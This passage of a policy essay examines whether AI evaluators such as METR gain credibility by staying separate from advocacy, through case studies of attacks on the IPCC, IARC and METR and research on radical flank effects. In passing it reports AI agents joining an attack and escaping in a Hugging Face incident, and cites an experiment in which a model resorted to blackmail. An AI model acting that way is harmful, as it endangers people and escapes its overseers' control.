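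These experiments don't test whether people trust a neutral report less when its publisher shares donors or staff with an advocacy campaign. Each showed people a scientist or journal that took a position itself, whereas Bass attacked METR for what its funders' other grantees were doing.

An experiment could test this directly. Participants would all read the same short summary of the Hugging Face investigation, including the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. The researchers would vary only what people learned about the evaluator:

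- It reports its findings and takes no position on policy.
- It also calls for stronger oversight of AI companies, without naming a law.
- It also endorses a specific licensing bill.
- It takes no position, but a separate group with the same main funder campaigns for the bill.
- It takes no position, and a separate group with different funders campaigns for the bill.

Half the participants in each group would then read a post attacking the evaluator, similar to Bass's. Afterwards, everyone would say how many agents they thought had taken part, how objective the evaluator was, and whether they would rely on its next report. Comparing the evaluator that endorses the bill with the one whose funder also pays for a campaign would show how much a separate organisation helps. Comparing the last two versions would show how much more separate funders help.

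This survey would need about 400 people in each of the ten groups, or 4,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Getting reliable results for Democrats and Republicans separately would take about 8,000 people. Even a survey that large would cost very little compared with what AI campaign groups now raise.

Congressional staff would be much harder to recruit. With 200 of them split between just two versions, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even a rough result would be useful, because an evaluator depends more on people who advise legislators than on the average reader of a Facebook post.

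## Do hostile critics respect the boundary?

Nobody has tested this experimentally, but opponents have attacked several expert bodies, and each attack was a rough test of whatever separation the body had maintained. These cases show how attackers respond to a boundary and whether other people side with them. They can't show how many attacks separation prevents, because critics who decide that a body isn't worth attacking leave no record.

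### The emails stolen from climate scientists

In November 2009, a few weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit keeps one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its scientists had helped write IPCC reports. Police concluded that an outsider had broken in over the internet but never identified the thief.

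Critics made little use of the scientists' ties to campaign groups, because quoting the scientists themselves was more effective. In a 1999 email, Phil Jones, later the unit's director, wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a decline in some tree-ring data, which stop matching thermometer readings after about 1960. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had replaced the mismatched years with thermometer readings. Scientists had discussed the mismatch openly in journals, but many people who heard the phrase assumed that temperatures were falling. A 2004 email was harder to defend. In it, Jones promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if that meant redefining what counted as peer-reviewed. The report eventually cited both papers.

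Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator told the BBC that the emails suggested "no relationship whatsoever between human activities and climate change". Nothing in the emails supported this claim, and the evidence for human influence came from many groups besides Jones's.

Three British inquiries in 2010, one by a parliamentary committee and two that the university commissioned, found no dishonesty in the research. The longest, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, criticised the scientists for a lack of openness and called the graph on the report cover misleading. Russell's team also built its own temperature record from public weather station data in about two days, and the result closely matched the unit's.

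Critics then looked for signs of bias among the investigators. Lord Oxburgh, who led one of the university's panels, also chaired a wind energy company. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned from Russell's team within hours of its launch, after critics found an interview in which he had already defended the scientists.

A better test came from someone with the opposite ties. Richard Muller, a physicist in California who had doubted the temperature records, started his own project to check them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil businessman Charles Koch. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, promised to accept whatever Muller found, even if it proved him wrong. That October, Muller's results agreed with the existing records, and he changed his mind. Watts rejected the results.

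The emails did cost climate scientists some trust. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that the Americans who lost trust were mainly conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Most Americans still trusted scientists more than other sources on climate change. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC, and the amendment's sponsor cited the emails. The Senate rejected the bill that contained the amendment. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, along with the UN climate treaty and dozens of other bodies, so the emails are unlikely to have been the main reason.

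The IPCC's rule against recommending policies did not protect it here, because the emails were about how scientists had treated data and rivals. The repeated analyses helped more, at least with people willing to look at them.

### A Greenpeace employee in an IPCC report

In May 2011 the IPCC released the summary of a special report on renewable energy. The press release opened with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050, given the right policies. When the full report came out a month later, Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger and longtime critic of the IPCC, traced the figure to the most optimistic of 164 scenarios reviewed for the report. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had helped to develop that scenario, and Greenpeace had published it with a renewables trade body. Teske was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it.

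The tie was real, and the IPCC had printed Teske's employer in its list of authors, though not in the press release. Critics also addressed the finding, pointing out that the scenario kept world energy use roughly flat and phased out nuclear power, and that the press release had presented the top of a very wide range. Renewables supplied more than 27% of the world's energy by 2050 in just over half of the scenarios, compared with 77% in this one.

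One of the angriest critics was Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who wanted strong action on climate change, so he was very unlikely to be attacking in bad faith. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC group responsible, replied that Teske was one of more than 120 authors and that a peer-reviewed journal had published the scenario. Both points were true, but neither explained why the press release had led with a campaign group's number.

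The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy that same May, before McIntyre wrote anything. The InterAcademy Council had recommended one the year before. The policy covers professional and financial interests that could significantly impair an author's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict if its holder gains nothing from it. The IPCC deals with opinions by choosing authors who disagree with one another. The policy doesn't ban authors from campaign groups or companies, and the IPCC has also used authors from ExxonMobil.

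The policy might have kept Teske from assessing his own scenario, but it wouldn't have corrected the press release. For that, someone in the press office needed to ask where the most quotable number had come from. As far as anyone has shown, the dispute brought the IPCC a few weeks of bad publicity and lost it the goodwill of some allies. A firmer boundary would have prevented this dispute more easily than any of the others, because the critics' whole story was that a campaigner had assessed his own work.

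### The cancer agency and glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, which the American company Monsanto made. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer, and leaves others to estimate the risk at normal exposure and to regulate the substance.

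Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had held senior posts in US health agencies, advised the IARC group that reviewed glyphosate. He also worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group. IARC published this tie and treated it as a conflict of interest. It made Portier an "invited specialist", who could share his knowledge but could not vote or draft the assessment of the cancer evidence. None of the 17 scientists who voted had such a tie to the fund.

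IARC had used both disclosure and recusal, but critics still attacked it over Portier. They noted that he had chaired an earlier committee that put glyphosate on IARC's list of priorities. That was a fair point, since recusing someone from a vote doesn't undo their earlier influence on the agenda.

Nine days after IARC announced its decision, Portier signed a contract with lawyers who were preparing cancer claims against Monsanto. In November 2015 he organised a letter from more than 90 scientists, which didn't mention his legal work. It urged the European Commission to disregard its own food safety agency, which had found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. He testified in 2017 that the lawyers had paid him about $160,000. Portier has said that the money didn't affect his scientific views, and a contract signed after the vote is weak evidence about the vote. IARC could not have disclosed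 a tie that didn't yet exist, but the undeclared payments gave critics a much better story than his declared job had.

Monsanto began planning its criticism of IARC's decision before the decision was made. An internal plan dated February 2015, which later came out in court cases, had a heading about orchestrating "outcry" over the decision. A company that expects an unwelcome finding can plan its response without knowing who will sit on the panel, so better separation of expertise from advocacy probably wouldn't have prevented this attack, though it would have changed its content.

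Other scientists addressed the finding itself. Regulators in Europe and the United States concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and a study of more than 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chairman of IARC's group, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished data from that study, which IARC's rules did not allow the group to consider. This criticism was more useful than any about Portier's employer because it concerned evidence that might have changed the result.

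IARC published a long rebuttal and kept its classification. In 2018 the US House science committee held a hearing on the agency, and the committee's chairman threatened IARC's American funding. Lawyers for cancer patients still relied on the classification, and in 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle the patients' claims.

### How the 2026 campaign reached METR

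The accusation behind the September 2026 campaign had been made before. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had catalogued hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules and traced much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism. The targets then were mainly campaigners and think tanks.

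On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon published widely read posts about leaving Anthropic. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the reaction hysteria. According to a Wall Street Journal article it quoted, Coxon trained new AI models and had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

Anthropic's chief executive then drew METR into the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first step was for each company to admit embedded evaluators, "such as METR". For the second and third, he asked governments to help companies coordinate, first among democracies and then worldwide. Although METR appeared only in brackets, as an example, it was now part of a political plan proposed by the head of a company it would inspect.

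The administration replied on 14 September. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax", and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. None of these statements was about METR, but that evening Bass wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from AI companies, so this was true only if money from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares counts as money from Anthropic.

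A day later, the accusation was about culture instead of money. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), in the New York Post, described METR as a group that believes in open borders and unusual pronouns. On 16 September two conservative sites picked up the theme in *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (Bolt, 2026) and *NYPost Looks Into Anthropic CEO's Woke Handpicked AI Watchdog Group* (Brett T., 2026). METR, which had been an example in brackets two days earlier, was now described as Amodei's friends. Redwood Research had worked on the same investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the headlines were about METR, the group that Amodei had named.

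Curi reported a more serious tie on 18 September. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but a careful reader would also want to know when he and OpenAI first discussed the post, which the spokesperson's reply doesn't cover. The same question arises when an evaluator is discussing a job.

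The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published its article on 21 September. The article compared AI safety to the efforts against online disinformation that many American conservatives resent. Its main example was Aviv Ovadya, who had proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook account in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. The article put METR in the same class of "ostensibly neutral experts", partly because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Bass had already objected to METR's private donors, so an evaluator that changed its funding to satisfy one of these critics would have given the other more to criticise.

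That week a memo against effective altruism was also circulating in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare, and named Amodei and his sister as people who had built its network. Both have denied belonging to the movement, and Anthropic had spent more than a year distancing itself from it, but the adviser cited their old connections and family ties under the heading "The Anthropic knot".

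In an article published in the Stanford Review on 29 October, Wang treated the July open letter, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation as parts of one premeditated effort. Some of the evidence was thin. Wang noted that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and that both had received donations linked to Anthropic. But legislators often respond quickly to a striking event, and bills on this subject were already in circulation. Wang also called Jason Crawford an effective altruist, but Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is unlikely to be part of a campaign to slow it down.

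Wang portrays the safety groups as a coordinated network, but accepted the basic facts of the attack and wrote that more than 1,200 agents had taken part in the escape. Two of those groups, METR and Redwood, had helped to establish that figure, and their own estimate was roughly the same.

### Who amplified the attacks

Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these arguments. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the arguments. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that METR can't be trusted. All nine had circulated for some time but rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the attention to METR.

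Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who think companies exaggerate AI's dangers to advertise it.

This is decent evidence that people with an interest in weak regulation helped to spread the attacks. It doesn't show that anyone directed them, since people who work in the same industry often say similar things without instructions. Johnston looked for accounts promoting the arguments, so he can't say what share of all the critics had industry ties. He also has a stake in the matter, because he runs The Midas Project, which campaigns to make AI companies more accountable and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared.

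Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) later found that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to share articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of these articles attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts were not labelled as sponsored, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nobody has shown that the payments covered attacks on METR.

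Paid critics can still be right, so it matters more whether Christiano joined OpenAI's board than whether anyone paid to publicise it.

### What happened to METR afterwards

Sixteen days after Bass's post, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. Josh Hawley, a Republican and usually an ally of Trump, chaired the subcommittee. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had been observed to do. The attacks on METR had therefore not made it unwelcome to every Republican. But Hawley had been pressing for stricter AI rules for years, so his invitation is weak evidence of how undecided senators viewed METR.

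The companies also kept using METR. Anthropic gave METR's team access in October, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. This is weak evidence that METR's reputation survived, because Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before the attacks began and few other organisations can do the work. Critics who think METR is too close to the companies will also take this continued work as confirmation.

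METR may have lost standing with the administration. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies. People were already suggesting replacements. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack. If the government eventually chooses official evaluators and leaves METR out, that would hurt METR much more than a week of bad headlines, but it would be hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

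Public worry about AI did not fall. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Anti-AI feeling also seemed to Forlini to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Blue Rose Research polling cited by Johnston suggested that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the previous year. These polls can't separate the effects of Coxon's warning, the statements by company heads and the attacks on effective altruism, which all came within a few days of one another. They also don't measure trust in METR, since someone can fear AI and still distrust its evaluators.

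The Centre for Effective Altruism decided to explain itself more openly. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said the attention had made people curious, and he cited attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign that the movement was growing again, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, also defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), citing The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support them. People who chose to learn about those ideas were probably more sympathetic from the start.

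The hostility also came from the left. In October the left-leaning New Republic published Gyauch-Lewis (2026), *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which accused Silicon Valley's rich of using the movement to justify their wealth and power. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy". An evaluator could cut every tie that offends Republicans and still face critics on the left who object to its billionaire funding.

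### Open advocates get attacked too

If attackers ignore the boundary, an expert body might question whether it is worth staying neutral. The experience of open advocates gives some idea of what it could face if it didn't.

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode AI and The Midas Project. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch article from that October, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had also publicly opposed its restructuring.

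Kwon had a reasonable argument for asking Encode about the lawsuit, since Encode had chosen to take part in it. But the demands went beyond the lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, who had moved from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then backing SB 53, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode. Even Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

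The subpoenas took up small groups' time and cost them legal fees, and they may have frightened others into silence. They did little visible damage to Encode's influence. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the next summer Encode helped organise the open letter from AI company employees.

Critics can't accuse a group of false neutrality if it advocates openly, but they can still attack it over money. Encode says itself that it campaigns, so OpenAI had nothing to gain by pointing that out and asked whether the group was secretly working for Musk. Similarly, Sacks accuses campaigners of following the agenda of a few billionaires, since they would admit to having an agenda.

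Distrust harms a neutral body more than an advocacy group. Encode can still campaign for a bill if half the legislature dislikes the group, but an evaluator loses much of its usefulness if half the legislature doesn't believe it. Still, people who distrust an evaluator's donors can accept its numbers, as Wang seems to have done.

### What a boundary can and can't do

In each attack on an expert body, critics either found a gap in the separation or went round it.

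| Case | What the body kept separate | What critics used | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2009 | Findings from policy recommendations | Scientists' private emails | Trust, mainly among conservatives |
| IPCC, 2011 | Little, since Teske assessed his own scenario | His job at Greenpeace | Some goodwill among allies |
| IARC, 2015 onwards | Portier from the drafting and the vote | His job at an advocacy group, then his legal fees | No funding that is known, though Congress threatened it |
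| METR, 2026 | Its work from campaigns and company money | Donors' other grants, staff opinions, a marriage | Possibly standing with the White House |

Separation doesn't seem to prevent attacks by people with a strong interest in making them. Monsanto planned its outcry before IARC decided, and Sacks had his accusation ready ten months before anyone applied it to METR. METR's donors and social ties had been public for years. The new factors in September 2026 were the political importance of its work and its mention in Amodei's plan.

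The boundary probably does affect how far an attack spreads. Critics could explain the Greenpeace case in one sentence, and it persuaded Lynas, who was on the IPCC's side. Bass had to go through a foundation, a share price, a grantmaker and a journalism charity to connect METR with campaigning, and reporters who covered the ties also printed METR's answers. A fair-minded journalist can question a long chain like that at several points. The New York Post dropped the chain and called METR's staff woke, which probably persuades only readers who already dislike such people. This is a judgement rather than a finding, because there are so few cases and METR's is less than three months old.

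The benefit of the boundary is clearest with people who are willing to be persuaded, including some harsh critics. Muller doubted a result but accepted it after checking it himself. Gyges based his case against METR on facts METR had published. People like these notice whether an adviser with a conflict of interest voted. But the boundary doesn't win over every critic. Watts had promised to accept the result, yet even an investigator with sceptical donors couldn't persuade him.

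The damage also came from actions that conflict policies rarely cover. The IPCC's press office chose Greenpeace's figure, Portier took legal work after the review, and a company's chief executive made METR part of his own campaign. An evaluator can't stop an ally from praising it, but it can reply the same day that it had no part in writing the ally's plan and takes no position on the rest of it. It could also ask anyone who signs a report to accept no paid work from the company, its opponents in court or related campaigns for a year after signing. Some good candidates would refuse those terms, but a year's wait would have prevented the most damaging part of the story about Portier, whose legal contract came nine days after the decision.

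## What separation does to political effectiveness

Keeping experts separate from advocates can protect an evaluator's reputation, but it makes the bills the evaluator cares about less likely to pass. Passing a law takes people who draft amendments, call legislators' offices and attend hearings, and these people are more effective when an expert works with them.

### What each side loses

Separation deprives advocates of the experts' authority. If a senator asks whether a model could break into a power company, an evaluator who tested this can answer from firsthand knowledge, while a campaigner can only cite the test. Campaigners recover some of this authority by quoting published work, as Lord Goldsmith did with Anthropic's blackmail experiment. But legislators ask many questions whose answers haven't been published yet.

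Separated experts lose influence over how other people use their findings. Suppose a bill covers only models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing, and an evaluator knows that newer models reach the same abilities with less. A policy team in the same office would hear about this in conversation, but a separate group might not learn of it until after the law had passed. The evaluator can prevent some of this without taking sides, because Pielke's science arbiter may answer factual questions. The evaluator can tell any legislator who asks which existing models the threshold would miss, and publish the answer.

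Separate groups also need their own directors, accountants, lawyers and boards, in a field short of experienced people. Their different messages may confuse the people they want to persuade. If an evaluator reports that a model has "plausibly" crossed a warning threshold in the same week that campaigners say AI could kill everyone, opponents of AI legislation will quote the evaluator against the campaigners.

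Speed may matter most near a vote. A committee of the California Assembly announced major changes to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, and the legislature gave the bill final approval two weeks later. An organisation that did both evaluation and advocacy could have asked its researchers that evening what the changes meant. An evaluator that gives advocates no private help would have had to write an analysis fit for everyone to read, which takes longer.

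### What each side gains

Campaigners can speak more freely when no research organisation has to answer for them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. The center parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast on which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Any employer would have found the remark hard to defend, but his broader plan to recruit people who worry about their children or a data centre near the school suits a campaign group better than a research charity. He now runs his own campaigning non-profit.

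Experts who avoid campaigns have a better chance of keeping access when power changes hands. Safety advocates working inside government won transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Trump rescinded the order. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls such successes fragile. Britain's AI Security Institute, which a Conservative government founded in 2023 to test models, survived the change to a Labour government the next year. The two cases fit the idea that testing bodies outlast policies that belong to one party, but they prove little, because there are only two of them and British parties disagreed less about AI than American ones did.

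Separation also limits the damage from some kinds of failure. When a lobbying group loses a vote, an evaluator that took no part need not be harmed. Separation protects much less against a donor's disgrace. FTX's collapse hurt the reputation of AI safety groups that had done nothing wrong, because they had taken its money or belonged to the same movement.

### Does a radical group help the moderates?

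Campaigners sometimes claim that having several groups also helps because an extreme one makes the others look reasonable. Sociologists call a radical group's effect on moderate ones, whether helpful or harmful, a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984, after finding that white donors gave more to moderate Black civil rights organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent. Radicals can also hurt moderates, when people dislike them because of what the radicals do.

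Correlations like Haines's can mislead, since groups may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about an activist group, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

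In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as dousing meat lorries in blood. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 out of 7 when the first group was peaceful and 5.25 when it was radical. In the climate change experiment, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 when the radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for the radicals themselves fell by much more than support for the moderates rose, dropping almost a full point out of 7 in the animal rights experiment.

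Simpson and colleagues also varied how much the first group demanded. For example, the group called for either a phase-out of fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or an end to all fossil fuels within one year. Unlike the group's tactics, extreme demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside an experiment, in work first reported by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov, a pollster, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

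The protest probably accounts for only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more points of support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, or a third of the total increase of 0.06. The annual UN climate summit was held in the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. Social Change Lab replies that general news about the climate should also have raised support for climate policies, yet awareness of Just Stop Oil went only with support for Friends of the Earth. That is a reasonable defence of the effect, but it is disappointing for anyone who wants a law, because the survey detected no gain in support for climate policies from the protest. Among people who already had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, support for those policies may even have fallen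 slightly.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave 1,698 people in Germany a news report of a climate protest. When the protesters blocked a road, support for their actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but feelings about other climate groups didn't change. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that radicals raised support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering (485 participants). In an American dispute over fracking (455 participants), the only effect was lower support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two more studies, in Australia and Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider movement.

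*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports the largest and least encouraging experiment, conducted on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Those who read about extreme protests became less willing to support the activists, join the climate movement or back policies such as a carbon tax, and the moderate group gained no support.

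So moderates seem to gain a little or nothing when radicals misbehave, and they rarely lose. This evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI safety, because PauseAI forbids its members to break the law and is radical in demanding a halt. AI companies fought SB 1047 even though it was fairly mild, and the bill was defeated. Some activists conclude that the movement should ask for far more, so that the next mild bill looks like a compromise. The experiments give that plan little support, since extreme demands alone didn't help the moderates. It could still work on legislators, who bargain over bills, unlike survey participants.

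Even where the effect exists, it is also of little use to an evaluator. The experiments measured support for a moderate campaign group. Encode might benefit from looking like the reasonable wing of a movement, but METR needs people to believe that it doesn't belong to any wing.

### Why the public has to see two groups

Participants in these experiments usually read separate descriptions of two groups with different names, one straight after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Simpson and colleagues point out that the result could shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were one or were closely allied. Republicans in their samples distinguished between the groups as well as Democrats did, but nobody in the experiments was trying to blur the difference.

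In 2023, the British protest group Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, and the Labour Party, then in opposition, had adopted a similar policy for the North Sea. They also shared a donor, the green energy businessman Dale Vince. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, called the protesters "pathetic", but the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, still described Labour as the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that in May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more people opposed it. Most of the change came from Conservative voters. By February 2025 opinion had swung back.

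Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments, especially about relying less on Russian energy, moved those voters more than the protests did. They have good reason to, since only 17 of the 250 people in one of their surveys could say with reasonable accuracy what Just Stop Oil wanted. Shapps's line may have done little by itself. Even so, it shows that a large party with its own leader and members and a record of insulting the protesters couldn't stop an opponent from treating the party and the protesters as one group.

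AI safety groups are in a much weaker position. Most British adults know Friends of the Earth, which has campaigned in Britain since the 1970s, while few Americans could say what METR or PauseAI does. Someone who first hears of both in a hostile post has no earlier impression of either to weigh against it.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

The dispute over whether AI safety should become a popular movement is largely about this danger. In September 2025, Leicht advised safety groups against trying to build one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. At the time, PauseAI's campaigns were growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known writers on extinction risk, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

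Leicht's first objection is that the policies keep changing. A movement needs a simple demand that lasts for years, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had. If people had rallied a few years earlier for a halt at the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, their demand would already have been useless. Supporters also can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. He expects such a movement to drift towards causes easier to rally around, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies.

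He also thinks organising public support can discredit it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits the opposition of populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which senators took to reflect real public feeling. If safety donors had paid to organise calls to senators, supporters of the ban could have dismissed all the callers as "astroturf", a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Legislators might then have ignored even the people who would have called anyway.

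Leicht's argument about shared money matters most for evaluators. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see them as clearly distinct, but he doubts that this is possible when the same donors pay for the protests and the policy research, and the same programmes train both sets of staff. MATS, for example, was by then also steering people towards movement building. With these ties, people would blame "AI safety" as a whole for every protester's mistake. He therefore wants donors to dissociate themselves from the movement and credible research groups to stay out of it.

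He would prefer narrow groups that each speak for people with a particular stake, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a youth organisation and made progress by working on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups can stick to one subject, and their mistakes would reflect less on evaluators because few people would think of them as AI safety groups.

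### The case for a broader base

People who want a movement reply that experts have already tried persuading officials quietly, and it hasn't produced strong laws. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told its staff that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. Favourable polls alone don't provide that support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and notes that the US federal government kept removing barriers for the industry. A legislator may know that most voters favour regulation but expect none of them to change their vote over it.

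Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that organised groups will shape what it does. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns won't be in the bill. Extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, so advocates who want to raise it may need allies to be heard at all. Even groups interested in AI policy seldom mention it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* found that fewer than 1% of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI explicitly mentioned existential risk.

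Leicht responds that a coalition that takes in every complaint about AI will give up its demands on extinction risk first. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who favours a movement, partly concedes this. She told Transformer that the climate movement can unite very different groups because they all want less warming, and she wondered whether people worried about copyright, jobs and rogue AI could agree on a similar goal.

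In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, the kind of event Leicht had feared. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Yet when critics attacked METR's credibility five months later, they relied mainly on its donors, its staff's opinions and a marriage. So far, shared funding has done evaluators more visible harm than protest has, which supports Leicht's warning about funding better than his warning about protest.

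Both sides think public pressure helped to defeat the ban on state laws, but they disagree about whether anyone can organise such pressure without discrediting it. That probably depends on who funds it. Critics can easily dismiss a protest group as a front for safety donors if it has the same main donor as METR, and the shared donor hurts METR too. It is hard to say the same of trade unions or churches that use their members' money to oppose an AI company. An evaluator can ask its donors whether they intend to fund a movement, though it can't settle whether there should be one.

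### Four choices for one institute

Consider an invented American charity with 30 staff and a budget of $9 million a year. It runs a respected benchmark that measures how much AI models could help someone attack a power grid. A bill in Congress would require companies to have outsiders test their most powerful models before release, and the staff badly want it to pass. The institute's largest donor also funds AI campaigns. It has four choices:

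- It can stay neutral, which means publishing results and answering legislators' questions but taking no position on the bill.
- It can disclose its ties, endorse the bill and lobby for it in its own name.
- It can create a sister group with its own staff and board to do the lobbying.
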